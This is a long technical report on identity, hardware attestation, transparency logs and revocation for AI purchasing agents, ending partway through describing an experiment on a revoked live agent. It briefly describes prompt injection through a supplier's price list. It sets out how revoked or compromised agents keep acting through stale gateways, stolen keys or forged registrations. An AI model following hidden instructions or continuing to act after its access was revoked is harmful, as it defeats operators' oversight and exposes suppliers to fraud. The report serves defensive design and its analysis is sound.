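|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A TPM, a security module in a computer | One identity per TPM |
| Portable | A physical smart card or security token | One identity per token |
| Enclave | A secure area of a processor | No physical limit |
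| Virtual | A protected key from a cloud provider | No physical limit on the provider |
| Declared | Ordinary software | None |

The ranking mainly reflects how hard it is to create agents in bulk. Moltbook had an average of almost 90 agents per person. At the portable level, that many agents would need about 90 tokens, which would cost about $4,500 at an illustrative price of $50 each. That might deter a spammer, but probably not a fraudster hoping to collect on a $50,000 invoice.

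None of the levels depends on what software the agent is running. An agent on an office computer full of malware could rank as sovereign because the computer has a suitable TPM. An agent on a cloud server would normally rank as virtual, even if its operator had measured every file. Drake's draft states that an identity implies nothing about an agent's software, model or behaviour, and that malware on the right machine can use the protected key to act as the agent. But a supplier that skims the draft may well assume that a sovereign agent is safe.

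The levels also depend on honest registrars, the companies that would enrol agents. A dishonest registrar could label a software key as a hardware key, and the central registry could not detect it. Even an honest registrar can't always check how a key is stored. If a device offers no attestation to outsiders, Drake lets the registrar accept the agent's own claim that its key is in an enclave, and his own registrar does this for Apple devices. An agent with a key in ordinary software could make the same claim and be accepted.

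Drake has a good plan for when a chip maker's certificates prove unreliable. The registry would mark every affected agent as no longer qualified for its level, but the agents would keep their identities and go on working. An agent with a second device from another maker could switch to it. Operators whose agents handle a lot of money should probably have that second device whichever registry they use.

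### What a valid attestation supports

People may take a valid attestation to mean that certain code is loaded, that a certain model is answering, or that the agent will behave well. How well it supports each claim depends on where the model runs. Many agents send their prompts to a model on another company's servers, and in that case measuring the agent's program doesn't cover the model.

| Claim | Model on another company's ordinary servers | Agent and model both on attested hardware |
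|---|---|---|
| This code is loaded | Well supported for the agent's own program, if the machine is in safe hands | Well supported, on the same condition |
| This model is answering | Rests on the model company's word | Supported, if someone has published a fingerprint of the model |
| This agent will behave | Supported only for limits that the measured code enforces | The same |

The claim about code is the best supported, but the measurement covers only what the machine loaded at the start. Agents often write and run scripts or download new tools partway through a task. Unless the system measures these too, the supplier's gateway receives the same approved value no matter what the agent has added.

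The furniture maker's attestation can show that its program sends prompts to a certain model company's address, and that company's web certificate shows that the program reached the right domain. Neither shows what the company runs behind that domain. The company could switch to a cheaper model, or update the current one, and the agent's measurement would not change. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a proof of which model is loaded, but a customer who reaches the model over the internet can get that proof only if the model company produces it.

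The model company could prove which model it is running by using confidential hardware and publishing a fingerprint for each version. This would reveal a change of model without disclosing the model itself. The agent's program could check the fingerprint each time it connected and stop if the check failed. The supplier could rely on this because it had already checked the agent's program. But the borrowed Nvidia attestation shows that these checks are only as reliable as the links between them. Another method is to run the same job with several independent operators and compare the results, since one honest operator is enough to expose a false answer. This works better for ordinary programs than for language models, which often answer the same question differently each time and may be available from only one company.

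Attestation gives the least support to the claim about behaviour. If someone hides an instruction in the supplier's price list and the agent follows it, every measured file is still in its approved state. Attestation can, however, support a claim about the ordinary code around the model. For example, if an auditor has confirmed that the furniture maker's program refuses any payment above $5,000, whatever the model outputs, a valid measurement gives the supplier good reason to believe that the limit is in force. Operators who want outsiders to trust their agents would do better to put a few strict limits in that code than to attest a model whose behaviour nobody can predict.

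### Tracking, and agents without approved hardware

A key that identifies one machine also lets others track it. Google shared keys among phones to prevent this, but sharing made leaks more damaging. Remote provisioning reduces both problems, because each app gets a different key and Google replaces the keys regularly. Google also uses separate servers, so the one that identifies the phone doesn't receive the keys the apps use. Bires says that Google therefore can't link a phone to its apps' keys, but outsiders have to trust Google to keep the servers separate.

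Drake's identifiers, by contrast, are permanent, and his draft describes them as intentionally a strong correlator. The registry would keep the hardware fingerprints secret, but every supplier would see the same identifier for the same agent, so two hinge suppliers could combine their records of what the furniture maker buys. The loss of privacy would be much worse for a person who uses one agent to book medical appointments and order groceries. The draft allows an agent to prove its level without revealing its identifier, but leaves the method to other documents.

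Improving security can make it harder to protect the privacy of whoever runs the agent. Intel's attestation reports already contain an identifier for the individual processor, and the location checks that defend against the TEE.fail attack depend on it. The identifier reveals less about a customer of a large data centre, where many customers share the machines, than about someone running an agent on a home computer.

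Hardware requirements also exclude some agents. Google vouches only for devices that have passed its tests for carrying Google's apps. Micay (2023) notes that devices without Google's certification can use their own attestation roots. But each service would have to decide to trust those roots, and Google says in its documentation that it knows of no device maker that has created one. Under Drake's rules, a used computer may be permanently barred from the sovereign level because a previous owner's agent has already taken its one identity. Software-only agents can still join at the lowest level, though services may treat them worse. An e-mail service that Drake runs already sets different sending limits by level.

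A supplier could still take small prepaid orders from any agent and ask for attestation only before extending credit, when it risks not being paid.

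## Recording every credential in public and watching the record

In 2011, seven weeks passed between DigiNotar's first false certificate and the first public warning. Google could not have searched for false certificates in its name, because CAs did not publish the certificates they signed. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the attack on DigiNotar led to Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates that CAs have issued. Logging doesn't prevent a false certificate, but it gives the owner of the name a chance to find it.

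### A log with four entries

A log's operator could cheat by deleting or changing an embarrassing entry. Hashes make this detectable. A hash is a fingerprint of a piece of data, 32 bytes long in these logs. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash.

Suppose a log holds four certificates. The operator hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get AB, c and d together to get CD, and AB and CD together to get the root.

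```
              root
            /      \
         AB          CD
        /  \        /  \
       a    b      c    d
```

Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. The operator signs the root and the number of entries, and this signed summary is a checkpoint.

Someone who holds the third certificate can check whether the log contains it by asking the operator for two hashes, d and AB. The holder computes c from the certificate, combines it with d to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the signed root. A match proves that the certificate is in the log. The two hashes form an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30.

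A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the log, not changed or removed. Suppose yesterday the log held only the first two certificates, so its root was AB, and a monitor (someone who checks the log for entries that should not be there) saved that value. Today the operator sends the monitor the hash CD. The monitor hashes the saved AB together with CD and compares the result with today's root. If the operator had altered either old entry, the left half of the tree would have a different hash and the check would fail.

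When a CA submits a certificate, the log usually doesn't add it immediately. It returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, typically 24 hours, and the CA puts the promise in the finished certificate. Browsers check the promise and skip the inclusion proof, so they don't have to wait for the log. According to IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone who has seen a promise can later demand the proof, and a log that can't produce it is provably faulty. This works well enough for certificates that last for months, but an agent's one-hour credential could expire before the log's deadline for adding it.

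CAs had little reason of their own to publish their mistakes, so Google made Chrome reject certificates issued after 30 April 2018 unless they come with promises from recognised log operators to record them. Apple introduced a similar rule later that year. If a CA refused to log its certificates, most visitors to its customers' sites would see an error page.

### What logging has caught

In 2015 Google used the logs to find a certificate for its own domain that Symantec's staff had created as a test. Log records later helped show that the CA WoSign had backdated certificates. In 2016 Facebook's monitoring found two unexpected certificates for parts of fb.com within hours of their issue. A hosting supplier had obtained them with permission from another Facebook team, which had not told the security staff. Certificates obtained by an attacker would have set off the same alarm.

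The logs helped less in the case of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service. In 2023 someone intercepted its traffic at two hosting companies in Germany, using valid certificates from Let's Encrypt. The certificates were in the public logs from April, but the administrator didn't discover the interception until October, after one of them expired and users began to see errors.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

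Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at the internet address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to translate domain names into addresses. Some of them check the resolver's certificate first. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates covering that address without Cloudflare's permission.

Fina said it had been testing its live issuing system and someone had entered the wrong addresses. The certificates listed domains such as test11.hr, most of them unregistered. The one that Cloudflare printed in full named a fictional company, TEST D.D. Fina's system had evidently signed the certificates without checking who controlled the domains or the address.

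An attacker with one of the private keys could have posed as the resolver and sent people to false websites, but only by intercepting their traffic, and only if their devices trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina, but Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. In iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, a Fina spokesperson said the keys had never left the company's control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this, but it found no evidence of misuse.

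Fina had published the certificates in the logs. It revoked five within about half an hour of issuing them and another four after 19 to 42 days, all before any outsider complained. The other three were still valid on 1 September 2025, when someone posted about the problem on the technology forum Hacker News. Fina had issued the first certificate more than 18 months earlier.

Cloudflare then lost two more days because staff misjudged reports that outsiders sent through its vulnerability programme on 2 and 3 September. Later on 3 September, the team saw a message on a public mailing list and contacted Fina and Microsoft within 80 minutes. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening. Fina revoked the last three the next morning, 102 days after issuing the oldest of them.

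Cloudflare should have been among the best at monitoring these logs, because it operates logs and alerts its customers to new certificates for their domains. But its alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses. The system also lacked good filters, and Cloudflare manages too many names for staff to keep up with manual reviews. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its own domains.

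Cloudflare was also lucky that the log entries existed. Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most software that connects to a DNS resolver does not. If Fina had kept the certificates out of the logs, devices that trusted Fina would still have accepted them, and Cloudflare might never have found out.

### Incomplete answers, outages and double histories

Most domain owners search the logs through a monitoring service, which may not show them every certificate. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compared five such services on about three million certificates for 6,000 websites. None could guarantee a complete list for a domain, and for some domains even their combined results were probably incomplete.

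An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the log has returned every matching record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that a log could return ten matching records when it holds twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, or the owner could download the whole log and search it locally. Records could also be sent to several independent logs and all of them queried, so that a record omitted by one can still be found in the others.

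Logs can also fail. In 2021, a single flipped bit corrupted an entry in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. The log had already signed a root that nobody could reproduce from its contents, so it had to stop accepting certificates. A year earlier, attackers broke into another DigiCert log, CT2, through a flaw in server-management software and may have exposed its signing key. Websites could mostly carry on as before because their certificates also carried proof that other logs had accepted them.

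A dishonest log operator is harder to deal with than a broken log. The operator could show the purchasing agent a tree that contains a false entry and show monitors another tree without it. Both roots would have valid signatures. A consistency proof between them would fail, but somebody has to obtain both roots to check.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a design for future web certificates, uses cosigners to guard against a log that shows different histories to different people. Cosigners are outside organisations that follow a log, check each new checkpoint against the previous one, and add their own signatures. An honest cosigner won't sign two conflicting histories, and the browser accepts a log's root only if enough cosigners have signed it. If a browser accepts a signature from any one of three cosigners, monitors should compare the histories that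 all three have signed, because a dishonest log operator could give each cosigner a different one.

### The Agent Name Service log

Courtney and colleagues want the ANS log to add a typical registration, renewal or revocation in under half a second. An entry becomes visible only when a signed checkpoint covers it, so the purchasing agent can get an inclusion proof at once instead of relying on a promise to add the entry later. The sales agent can also attach this proof, which the draft calls a receipt, to its published description, so the purchasing agent can check it without contacting the log. Both features suit agents better than the web's system, in which logs promise to add a certificate within 24 hours.

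ANS is weaker than web logging at refusing unlogged certificates, which is what made web logging work. When the purchasing agent calls, the draft's connection procedure has the supplier check the agent's identity certificate but not look for it in the log. An attacker who stole the private CA's key could therefore sign identity certificates without logging them, and suppliers would accept them. When the agent checks the supplier, an attacker who can block the agent's connection to the log can remove the log check, because the agent falls back from Gold to Silver. Gateways should refuse identity certificates that arrive without a receipt.

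Courtney and colleagues acknowledge another risk. One organisation may run both the registration authority and the log, as GoDaddy's service appears to do, and anyone who compromised that organisation could forge events with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root on a public distributed ledger, a record that many separate computers maintain together. Nobody can then replace the log's history or backdate an event without contradicting the ledger.

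This anchoring is useful, but it doesn't show whether a domain's owner asked for a registration. Suppose an intruder at such an organisation registers a false sales agent under the supplier's domain today. The log adds the event with the correct time, and the ledger records a root that covers it. Every proof will be valid, although the supplier requested nothing. At Silver, the supplier's DNS records give some protection, because the draft forbids the registration authority to change the certificate fingerprints in those records. Otherwise, someone has to read the log and recognise the entry as false.

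The draft's steps for a high-assurance check also don't include a comparison with the ledger. A purchasing agent that received a doctored version of the log would accept it, and the fraud would surface only if someone compared the roots later. Putting cosigners' signatures in each receipt would be better, since the agent could check them immediately. Letting one organisation's authority register agents in another organisation's log would also help, but Courtney and colleagues list such a federated system as future work.

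### Using the log as a clock

Figuera uses a log to record what agents do. Today, most records of an agent's actions come from the agent or its operator, so a compromised agent or a dishonest operator can alter them. In Figuera's protocol, called Sello, the service that receives the agent's call writes the record. When the purchasing agent places an order, the supplier's system records the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts this record so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with the supplier's key, and publishes it in a log. The furniture maker later finds the records by searching for a hash of the access token its agent used.

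The log's own timestamp stops a thief from backdating notes signed with a stolen key. Suppose a thief steals the supplier's key on 10 March and the supplier revokes it on 12 March. On 20 March the thief signs a note of an order that never happened and dates it 1 March. Anyone who relied on that date would accept the note, because the key was still valid on 1 March. Sello rejects it because the log received it on 20 March, after the revocation. Genuine notes logged before the revocation stay valid.

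The idea is sound but less novel than Figuera suggests, because software makers have long used outside timestamps in a similar way. It doesn't help with notes that the thief logs on 11 March, before the revocation. It also depends on a trustworthy clock, so the supplier shouldn't run the log itself.

The method needs little computing or storage. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds of computing to create each note, which takes up less than half a kilobyte. Getting services to take part is harder because they have no reason to, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. An agent that avoids participating services also leaves no trace, so the furniture maker can't tell it from an agent that did nothing.

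### Ten million agents

If ten million agents each renewed a credential every hour and every credential went into one log, the log would gain 240 million entries a day, or about 2,800 a second. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin et al., IETF draft, May 2026) puts web certificate issuance across all CAs at about 444,000 an hour in June 2025. The agent log would grow at more than 22 times that rate.

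The proofs would still be small. A tree with 28 levels has room for 268 million entries, so an inclusion proof for one day's log needs 28 hashes, or 896 bytes. After a year the log would hold about 88 billion entries, and a proof would need 37 hashes, or roughly 1.2 kilobytes.

Reading the log would take far more work than checking a proof. In 2019 monitors had to process about 5 million records a day, or 28 gigabytes, which Li and colleagues considered impractical for ordinary domain owners. At the same record size, 240 million entries a day would be about 1.4 terabytes. A few large companies could process that much, and the furniture maker would have to trust one of them to report everything. Even a fast alert might arrive after the false credential had expired. It could still reveal that an issuer had been compromised, but it would usually be too late to protect the first victim.

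Logging only registrations, as ANS does, avoids most of this volume. Suppose the ten million agents are copies of 50,000 registered versions, and each version changes once a week. The log then gets about 7,000 new entries a day, and a registration authority could handle 24,000 a day at ANS's target rate. The furniture maker could check every entry under its own domain with a simple script.

A registration log can't reveal misuse of a registered name. If the furniture maker signs short-lived credentials for its own agents, as in AIMS, anyone who steals the signing key can create credentials for any number of impostors, and the public log will still show one properly registered purchasing agent.

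### Certificates that start in the log

Merkle Tree Certificates, which browser makers and CAs plan to introduce on the web, suggest a way to record short-lived credentials as well. The main reason for the change is that quantum computers may one day forge today's signatures. Replacement signatures are much larger, at 2,420 bytes for one common type compared with 64 bytes for a compact signature today. A connection to a website now involves several signatures, including one for each log's promise to record the certificate, so replacing them all with larger ones would slow the web down.

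At present a CA signs a certificate and sends it to outside logs. The new design reverses the order:

1. The CA checks the applicant as before and adds an entry to its own log.
2. It signs a checkpoint, so that one signature covers every certificate in the latest batch.
3. Cosigners confirm that the log has only grown, and sign as well. Some also keep a full copy for monitors to read.
4. The finished certificate contains the applicant's details, an inclusion proof and these signatures.

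Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes it as impossible to issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. The certificate does have to be in the tree, but "public" is slightly too strong. Unless browsers require a cosigner that keeps a copy, a CA could log an entry and then refuse to show it to anyone. If it did, monitors would still see a gap at a known position, and browsers could block whatever was there.

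An optional smaller version needs no signatures. Browsers download hashes of recent batches in the background, and a certificate then needs only a proof of about 736 bytes. This wouldn't suit an agent with a one-hour credential, because if the hashes came out hourly, the credential would have expired or nearly expired by the time relying parties received the hash for its batch.

The version with signatures would work. If one issuer served all ten million agents and signed a checkpoint every two seconds, each batch would contain about 5,600 credentials. Proving that a credential is in the batch would take 13 hashes, or 416 bytes, plus the signatures. The issuer would sign once per batch instead of 5,600 times. It could also delete entries some time after they expired, although victims of fraud may need those records months later.

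An operator could go further and keep the contents of its log private. The simplest cosigners receive only hashes, and Benjamin and colleagues expect them to be cheap to run. The furniture maker could log every credential it issues, have outsiders cosign the checkpoints, and attach to each credential a proof that it is in the log. Suppliers would have to refuse credentials without a proof. A thief who had stolen only the signing key could not get cosigners to accept a second version of the log. If he used the furniture maker's own system, his credentials would appear in its log, where the company could find them. None of the agent proposals described so far works this way.

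| What the public log holds | New public entries a day | Detects a false registration? | Detects extra credentials for a registered agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hourly credential | 240 million | Only if registrations are logged too | Yes, if someone reads it all |
| Registrations only | About 7,000 | Yes | No |
| Registrations, with each operator keeping a private, cosigned log of credentials | About 7,000 | Yes | Yes, if suppliers demand proofs and the operator reads its log |

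The third arrangement seems best for most companies, but it requires technology that is still being tested on the web. Chrome and Cloudflare are testing Merkle Tree Certificates on real traffic, backing each one with an ordinary certificate in case something fails. Google plans to bring in experienced log operators in early 2027 and to open the system to more CAs in the third quarter of that year. Let's Encrypt, which has run transparency logs since 2019, said in June 2026 that it aimed to launch a test service late that year and a production service in 2027.

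### Who would read an agent log

Cloudflare's experience suggests that having people review alerts won't work for a company with thousands of agents. The operator already knows which registrations it has requested, so software can instead compare that list with the log every few minutes and raise an alarm about any logged registration that isn't on the list. DigiNotar's automated test found the false certificates by the same kind of comparison.

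ANS expects scoring services to read the record, but a bank or large supplier could also search it for agents at look-alike domains, much as Vincent Lynch used certificate logs to count names containing "PayPal". Small businesses that rent their agents probably won't read it, so the registration authority should notify a domain's existing contact whenever someone registers an agent there.

The same openness helps competitors and attackers. An ANS entry shows the agent's name, its domain and version, its registration and expiry dates, and sometimes a code that identifies the company. If the furniture maker registered an agent called "Vietnam supplier negotiation", its rivals would learn about the plan before the negotiations began. They could also see how often the company updates its agents, and if it revoked version 1.0.1 a day after registering it, they could guess that the update had gone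 badly. A public log of hourly credentials would reveal more, because changes in the number of running agents would track the company's workload. A private log with outside cosigners hides the names, but a checkpoint still contains the total number of entries, so the company might want to add dummy entries.

Web certificates have already caused leaks of this kind. Scheitle and colleagues (2018) logged certificates for random, unpublished domain names, and strangers began looking up those names within minutes. Operators should assume the same will happen with agents and choose names that reveal nothing. Encryption doesn't remove the problem. Sello hides what the purchasing agent ordered, but its public notes still show which service signed them and which ones involve the same access token.

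Log queries can also reveal business plans. When the purchasing agent asks the ANS log about the sales agent, the log's operator may learn that the furniture maker is considering this supplier. Courtney and colleagues leave the privacy of such queries to the search services built on top of ANS. If the sales agent sends a receipt directly, the purchasing agent doesn't need to query the log, but the receipt can't show whether anyone has since revoked the registration.

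## Making a revocation take effect everywhere

Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's private key, and the furniture maker notices an hour later. The issuer can record a revocation in under a second, but the thief can keep placing orders with any supplier whose gateway hasn't received it. CAs have had the same problem with browsers since the 1990s.

### How browsers learn about revoked certificates

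CAs began with certificate revocation lists (CRLs), which are signed files containing the serial numbers of revoked certificates, with dates and sometimes reasons. Each certificate gives the address of its list, and a browser has to download the whole list to check a single website. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the median certificate's list was 51 kilobytes and the largest lists reached 76 megabytes. A browser can keep a copy for a while, but the copy won't include newer revocations.

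The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the long list with a query about one certificate. The CA sends back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is small, but the browser has to wait for it before loading the page. The CA also learns which site someone at a particular IP address is visiting.

Both methods depend on a server that may be down. If browsers refused every certificate whose status they couldn't fetch, one CA's outage would make all its customers' websites unreachable. Most browsers therefore accepted these certificates, a policy called soft-fail.

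Soft-fail is harmless when a server breaks by accident, but it does not stop an attacker. A thief who has stolen the bank's key still has to redirect the customer's connection to his own machine, for example by running the café's Wi-Fi. From there he can also block her browser's query to the CA, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the CA's signed answer and sends it along with its certificate. This removes most of the delay, and the CA no longer learns who is visiting the site. But a thief can leave the answer out, and a browser that uses soft-fail will accept the certificate anyway. CAs tried to close this gap with a marker called Must-Staple, which means the browser should refuse the certificate if no answer comes with it. Very few website owners asked for the marker, and Let's Encrypt planned to start rejecting requests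 for it in May 2025.

Browser makers then began to deliver revocations in advance. Google collects the CAs' lists and sends Chrome a selection of entries, called a CRLSet. The café attacker can't remove an entry already on the customer's laptop. However, Google capped the file at 250 kilobytes, which left out nearly all revocations. Liu, Tome and colleagues counted about 11.5 million revoked certificates, and only 41,105 of them had ever appeared in a CRLSet.

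Firefox now gets the full set of revocations through a system called CRLite, for about 300 kilobytes of updates a day according to Mozilla. CRLite saves space by storing a compact filter instead of serial numbers. This kind of filter catches every revoked certificate but flags some valid ones by mistake. Transparency logs list practically every public certificate, so Mozilla can test them all and correct the mistakes before sending out the filter. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes Firefox as the only browser with fast, comprehensive revocation checks that reveal nothing about a user's browsing, even to Mozilla.

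Agent issuers couldn't easily copy CRLite, because nobody has a complete list of the agent credentials in use.

### Heartbleed and the browser tests

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many web servers. An attacker could send a tiny message labelled as 64 kilobytes long, and the server would reply with that much of its memory, which might include its private key. The attack left no record, so anyone who ran a vulnerable server had to fix the software, get a certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

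Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, measured how many certificates owners replaced and revoked after Heartbleed was announced. From roughly weekly scans of the whole internet, they picked out certificates for the million most popular domains and found 107,712 unexpired ones that vulnerable servers had been using. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced only 27% of these and revoked fewer than 13%.

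Even the owners who replaced certificates because of Heartbleed left 60% of the old ones unrevoked, so anyone who had stolen an old key could go on using it. About 4% of the replacements reused the old key, which made replacing the certificate pointless.

People caused the delay. The number of revocations dropped every weekend, even in the first weeks of the emergency, although 95% of the CAs' revocation lists were less than a day old and could have included new entries. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether website owners or CA staff were responsible. An agent platform can avoid much of this delay by automatically revoking the old credential whenever an operator replaces a key that may have leaked.

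Liu, Tome and colleagues then tested whether browsers would detect a revocation. They created their own root certificate, installed it in 30 combinations of browser and operating system, and built 244 test cases in which they had revoked a certificate or made its status unavailable. With default settings, no browser both made all the checks and rejected the certificate when it couldn't get its status. Internet Explorer came closest. Several browsers treated a status of "unknown" as "good".

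Mobile browsers did not check whether certificates had been revoked. Android browsers requested a stapled revocation status from the website but ignored it, even when the status was "revoked". Those results are now more than ten years old, and CRLite has since been extended to Firefox on Android, according to Mozilla's bug tracker.

### The end of OCSP and the move to short lifetimes

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only in lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not record who visited which site, but it could have done so by accident or under a court order. The service was also a burden to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak, more than 140,000 a second, most of them through a donated content delivery network.

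Google Trust Services postponed its own withdrawal of OCSP to 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time to remove their dependence on it (*October 2025*, 2025). Anyone who designs a revocation service for agents should expect the same difficulty in changing it later.

Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage when revocation fails. A thief who steals a key at a random moment can use it, on average, for half the certificate's lifetime if nobody stops him.

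| Longest lifetime | When it applies | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Until March 2026 | 199 days |
| 200 days | From March 2026 | 100 days |
| 100 days | From March 2027 | 50 days |
| 47 days | From March 2029 | About 23 days |
| About 6 days | Optional, from Let's Encrypt | About 3 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's rules don't require six-day certificates to carry revocation information. Many of these certificates would expire before a revocation list reached every browser.

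### Letting an agent's credential expire

AIMS applies the same reasoning to agents and offers short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. Kasselman and colleagues add that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials. In *From Years to Seconds* (2024), Ryan Hurst, who advises a company in this field, goes further and calls revocation irrelevant for programs that run for seconds or minutes, because their credentials expire before anyone could revoke them.

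Expiry has an advantage over every method described so far because it requires no message. The supplier's gateway compares the expiry date in the credential with its own clock. An attacker who cuts the gateway off from the issuer cannot keep an expired credential working without also changing that clock.

The weakness of this approach is that a credential keeps working until it expires. Suppose the agent, or a thief with its key, takes 2 actions a second, and the furniture maker decides at a random moment to stop renewing an hourly credential. On average, the credential has 30 minutes left, enough for 3,600 more actions. A revocation that reached the gateways in five minutes would let through 600.

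The hourly figure is also optimistic. Programs usually renew early so that a brief fault doesn't stop them. If the agent renews after 30 minutes, its credential always has between 30 and 60 minutes left.

| How the agent is stopped | Average time left | Further actions at 2 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Daily credential expires | 12 hours | 86,400 |
| Hourly credential expires, renewed halfway through | 45 minutes | 5,400 |
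| Hourly credential expires, renewed at the last moment | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Revocation reaches every gateway in five minutes | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Five-minute credential expires, renewed at the last moment | 2.5 minutes | 300 |
| Revocation reaches every gateway in ten seconds | 10 seconds | 20 |

These figures count from when someone decides to stop the agent, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the problem. They also hold only if the gateway checks the expiry date before every action. Many systems check a certificate only when a connection opens, so an agent that keeps its connection open could continue for hours.

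Access tokens can further prolong a retired agent's access. Under the Workload Authorization Grant, the agent could exchange its last five-minute statement for a one-hour access token just before the statement expires. It would keep its access for up to 65 minutes, or 7,800 actions. However, Carleton forbids refresh tokens, which would let an agent get new access tokens without returning to the platform for a new statement.

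With expiry alone, the supplier also can't tell whether an agent stopped because its task was finished or because someone stole its key. A revocation notice would give the supplier a reason to review the last hour's orders.

An hourly credential with no revocation is probably good enough for an agent that reads public price lists. For an agent that can spend money, 3,600 unwanted actions are far too many, so the operator should have both a short credential lifetime and a way to send revocations. A revocation can stop the agent quickly, and the short lifetime limits the damage if the revocation doesn't arrive.

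### When renewal fails

An operator could try to do without revocation notices by cutting the lifetime of credentials to five minutes, but every agent would then depend on the issuer being available almost all the time.

Suppose agents renew halfway through each credential's lifetime and the issuer goes down. With hourly credentials, no agent stops during the first 30 minutes, and the last one stops after 60. With five-minute credentials, the first agents stop after two and a half minutes, and all have stopped after five. Staff can often repair a fault within half an hour but rarely in two minutes. Automatic renewal therefore prevents outages caused by a forgotten expiry date but creates a new risk of outages whenever the renewal system breaks.

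Forgotten expiry dates can cause serious outages. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people on Britain's O2 network for most of a day. Automatic renewal could well have prevented it.

The volume of renewals also rises. Ten million agents renewing every five minutes would need about 33,000 new credentials a second. Let's Encrypt's own servers handled about 15,000 OCSP queries a second at peak, because the delivery network answered the rest from stored copies. An issuer can't reuse stored credentials this way, since each one needs a new signature and perhaps a new check of the agent's software. Under AIMS, however, each operator signs for its own agents, so no single issuer would have to handle the whole load.

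Hurst's argument fits an agent that pays one invoice and shuts down much better than one that keeps working. Carleton expects some agents on hosted platforms to last for weeks or months, and an agent with an hourly credential would renew it at least 2,160 times in 90 days. Each renewal is a chance to check the agent again, but a compromised agent that passes the checks will keep getting new credentials until somebody decides to stop it. The next section covers who may make that decision.

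The operator also needs a plan for when a long-running agent loses its credential halfway through a task. If the purchasing agent has paid a deposit but not yet confirmed the delivery address, stopping it immediately leaves the supplier unsure where to deliver. The operator should keep a record of unfinished tasks outside the agent, so that a person or a replacement agent can complete or cancel them.

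### Sending warnings between organisations

The security warnings in AIMS can make a revocation take effect before the credential expires. They can be sent through the Shared Signals Framework (SSF), an OpenID Foundation standard for sending security events from one organisation's systems to another's. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of these events, such as "session revoked".

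Suppose the furniture maker stops its purchasing agent. Its identity server signs a short notice naming the session and sends it to a receiver at the hinge supplier. The server can push the notice immediately or hold it until the receiver requests new notices. When the receiver confirms receipt, the server marks the notice as delivered. The supplier's gateways should then delete any stored permission for that session.

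AIMS requires the supplier to do this "without undue delay" but sets no time limit. Two companies that depend on these notices should agree on a limit in seconds and test whether they meet it.

Gateways store permissions because asking the issuer about every call would be slow. A revocation therefore has to reach every stored copy, and the sender normally can't tell whether it has.

### The gateway experiment

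Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what can happen after the receiver confirms delivery. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender places a signed notice in its queue.
3. The receiver confirms that the notice has arrived.
4. The receiver verifies the notice and stores it.
5. Every gateway blocks the agent and returns a receipt.
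6. No forbidden action takes effect at any gateway during a set period afterwards.

A system that reports a revocation as successful after the third or fourth stage may be wrong, and its own records won't show the error. Two revocations can have identical records up to the moment of storage even if the gateways blocked the agent in one case and never received the instruction in the other.

For the main experiment, Liu, Yu and Zhang rented 16 servers from Amazon. Eight were gateways, and the others included two receivers and an identity server called Keycloak. Each receiver passed notices on to four gateways. The test used 225 actions, each of which created a file or added a row to a database. The researchers counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports.

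When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 actions after the revocation. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways, and left everything else running. That receiver still accepted, confirmed and stored the revocation notice, but its gateways allowed all 112 actions they received, and every one took effect. Once the researchers removed the block, the notice reached the gateways and they refused every action again.

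They repeated this 30 times, then built a second set of 16 servers and did it 30 more times, getting 112 of 225 (49.78%) every time. The percentage comes from the test's design, in which half the gateways lost their connection and those gateways handled 112 of the actions. The experiment doesn't show what share of revoked agents keep working in practice or how often such a fault happens.

The same weakness appeared with a different policy engine and a different way of causing the fault, and 112 of the 225 actions again took effect. A backup channel wouldn't necessarily help, because Keycloak had marked the notice as delivered, and a receiver that checked again later would have found nothing.

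#### A live agent after revocation

Those tests used actions fixed in advance, but a real agent reacts to what happens. So Liu, Yu and Zhang ran an existing benchmark agent on ten file and database tasks, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini. They revoked its access just after its first tool call finished, before it saw the result. They ran each task twice with working gateways and twice with the fault.

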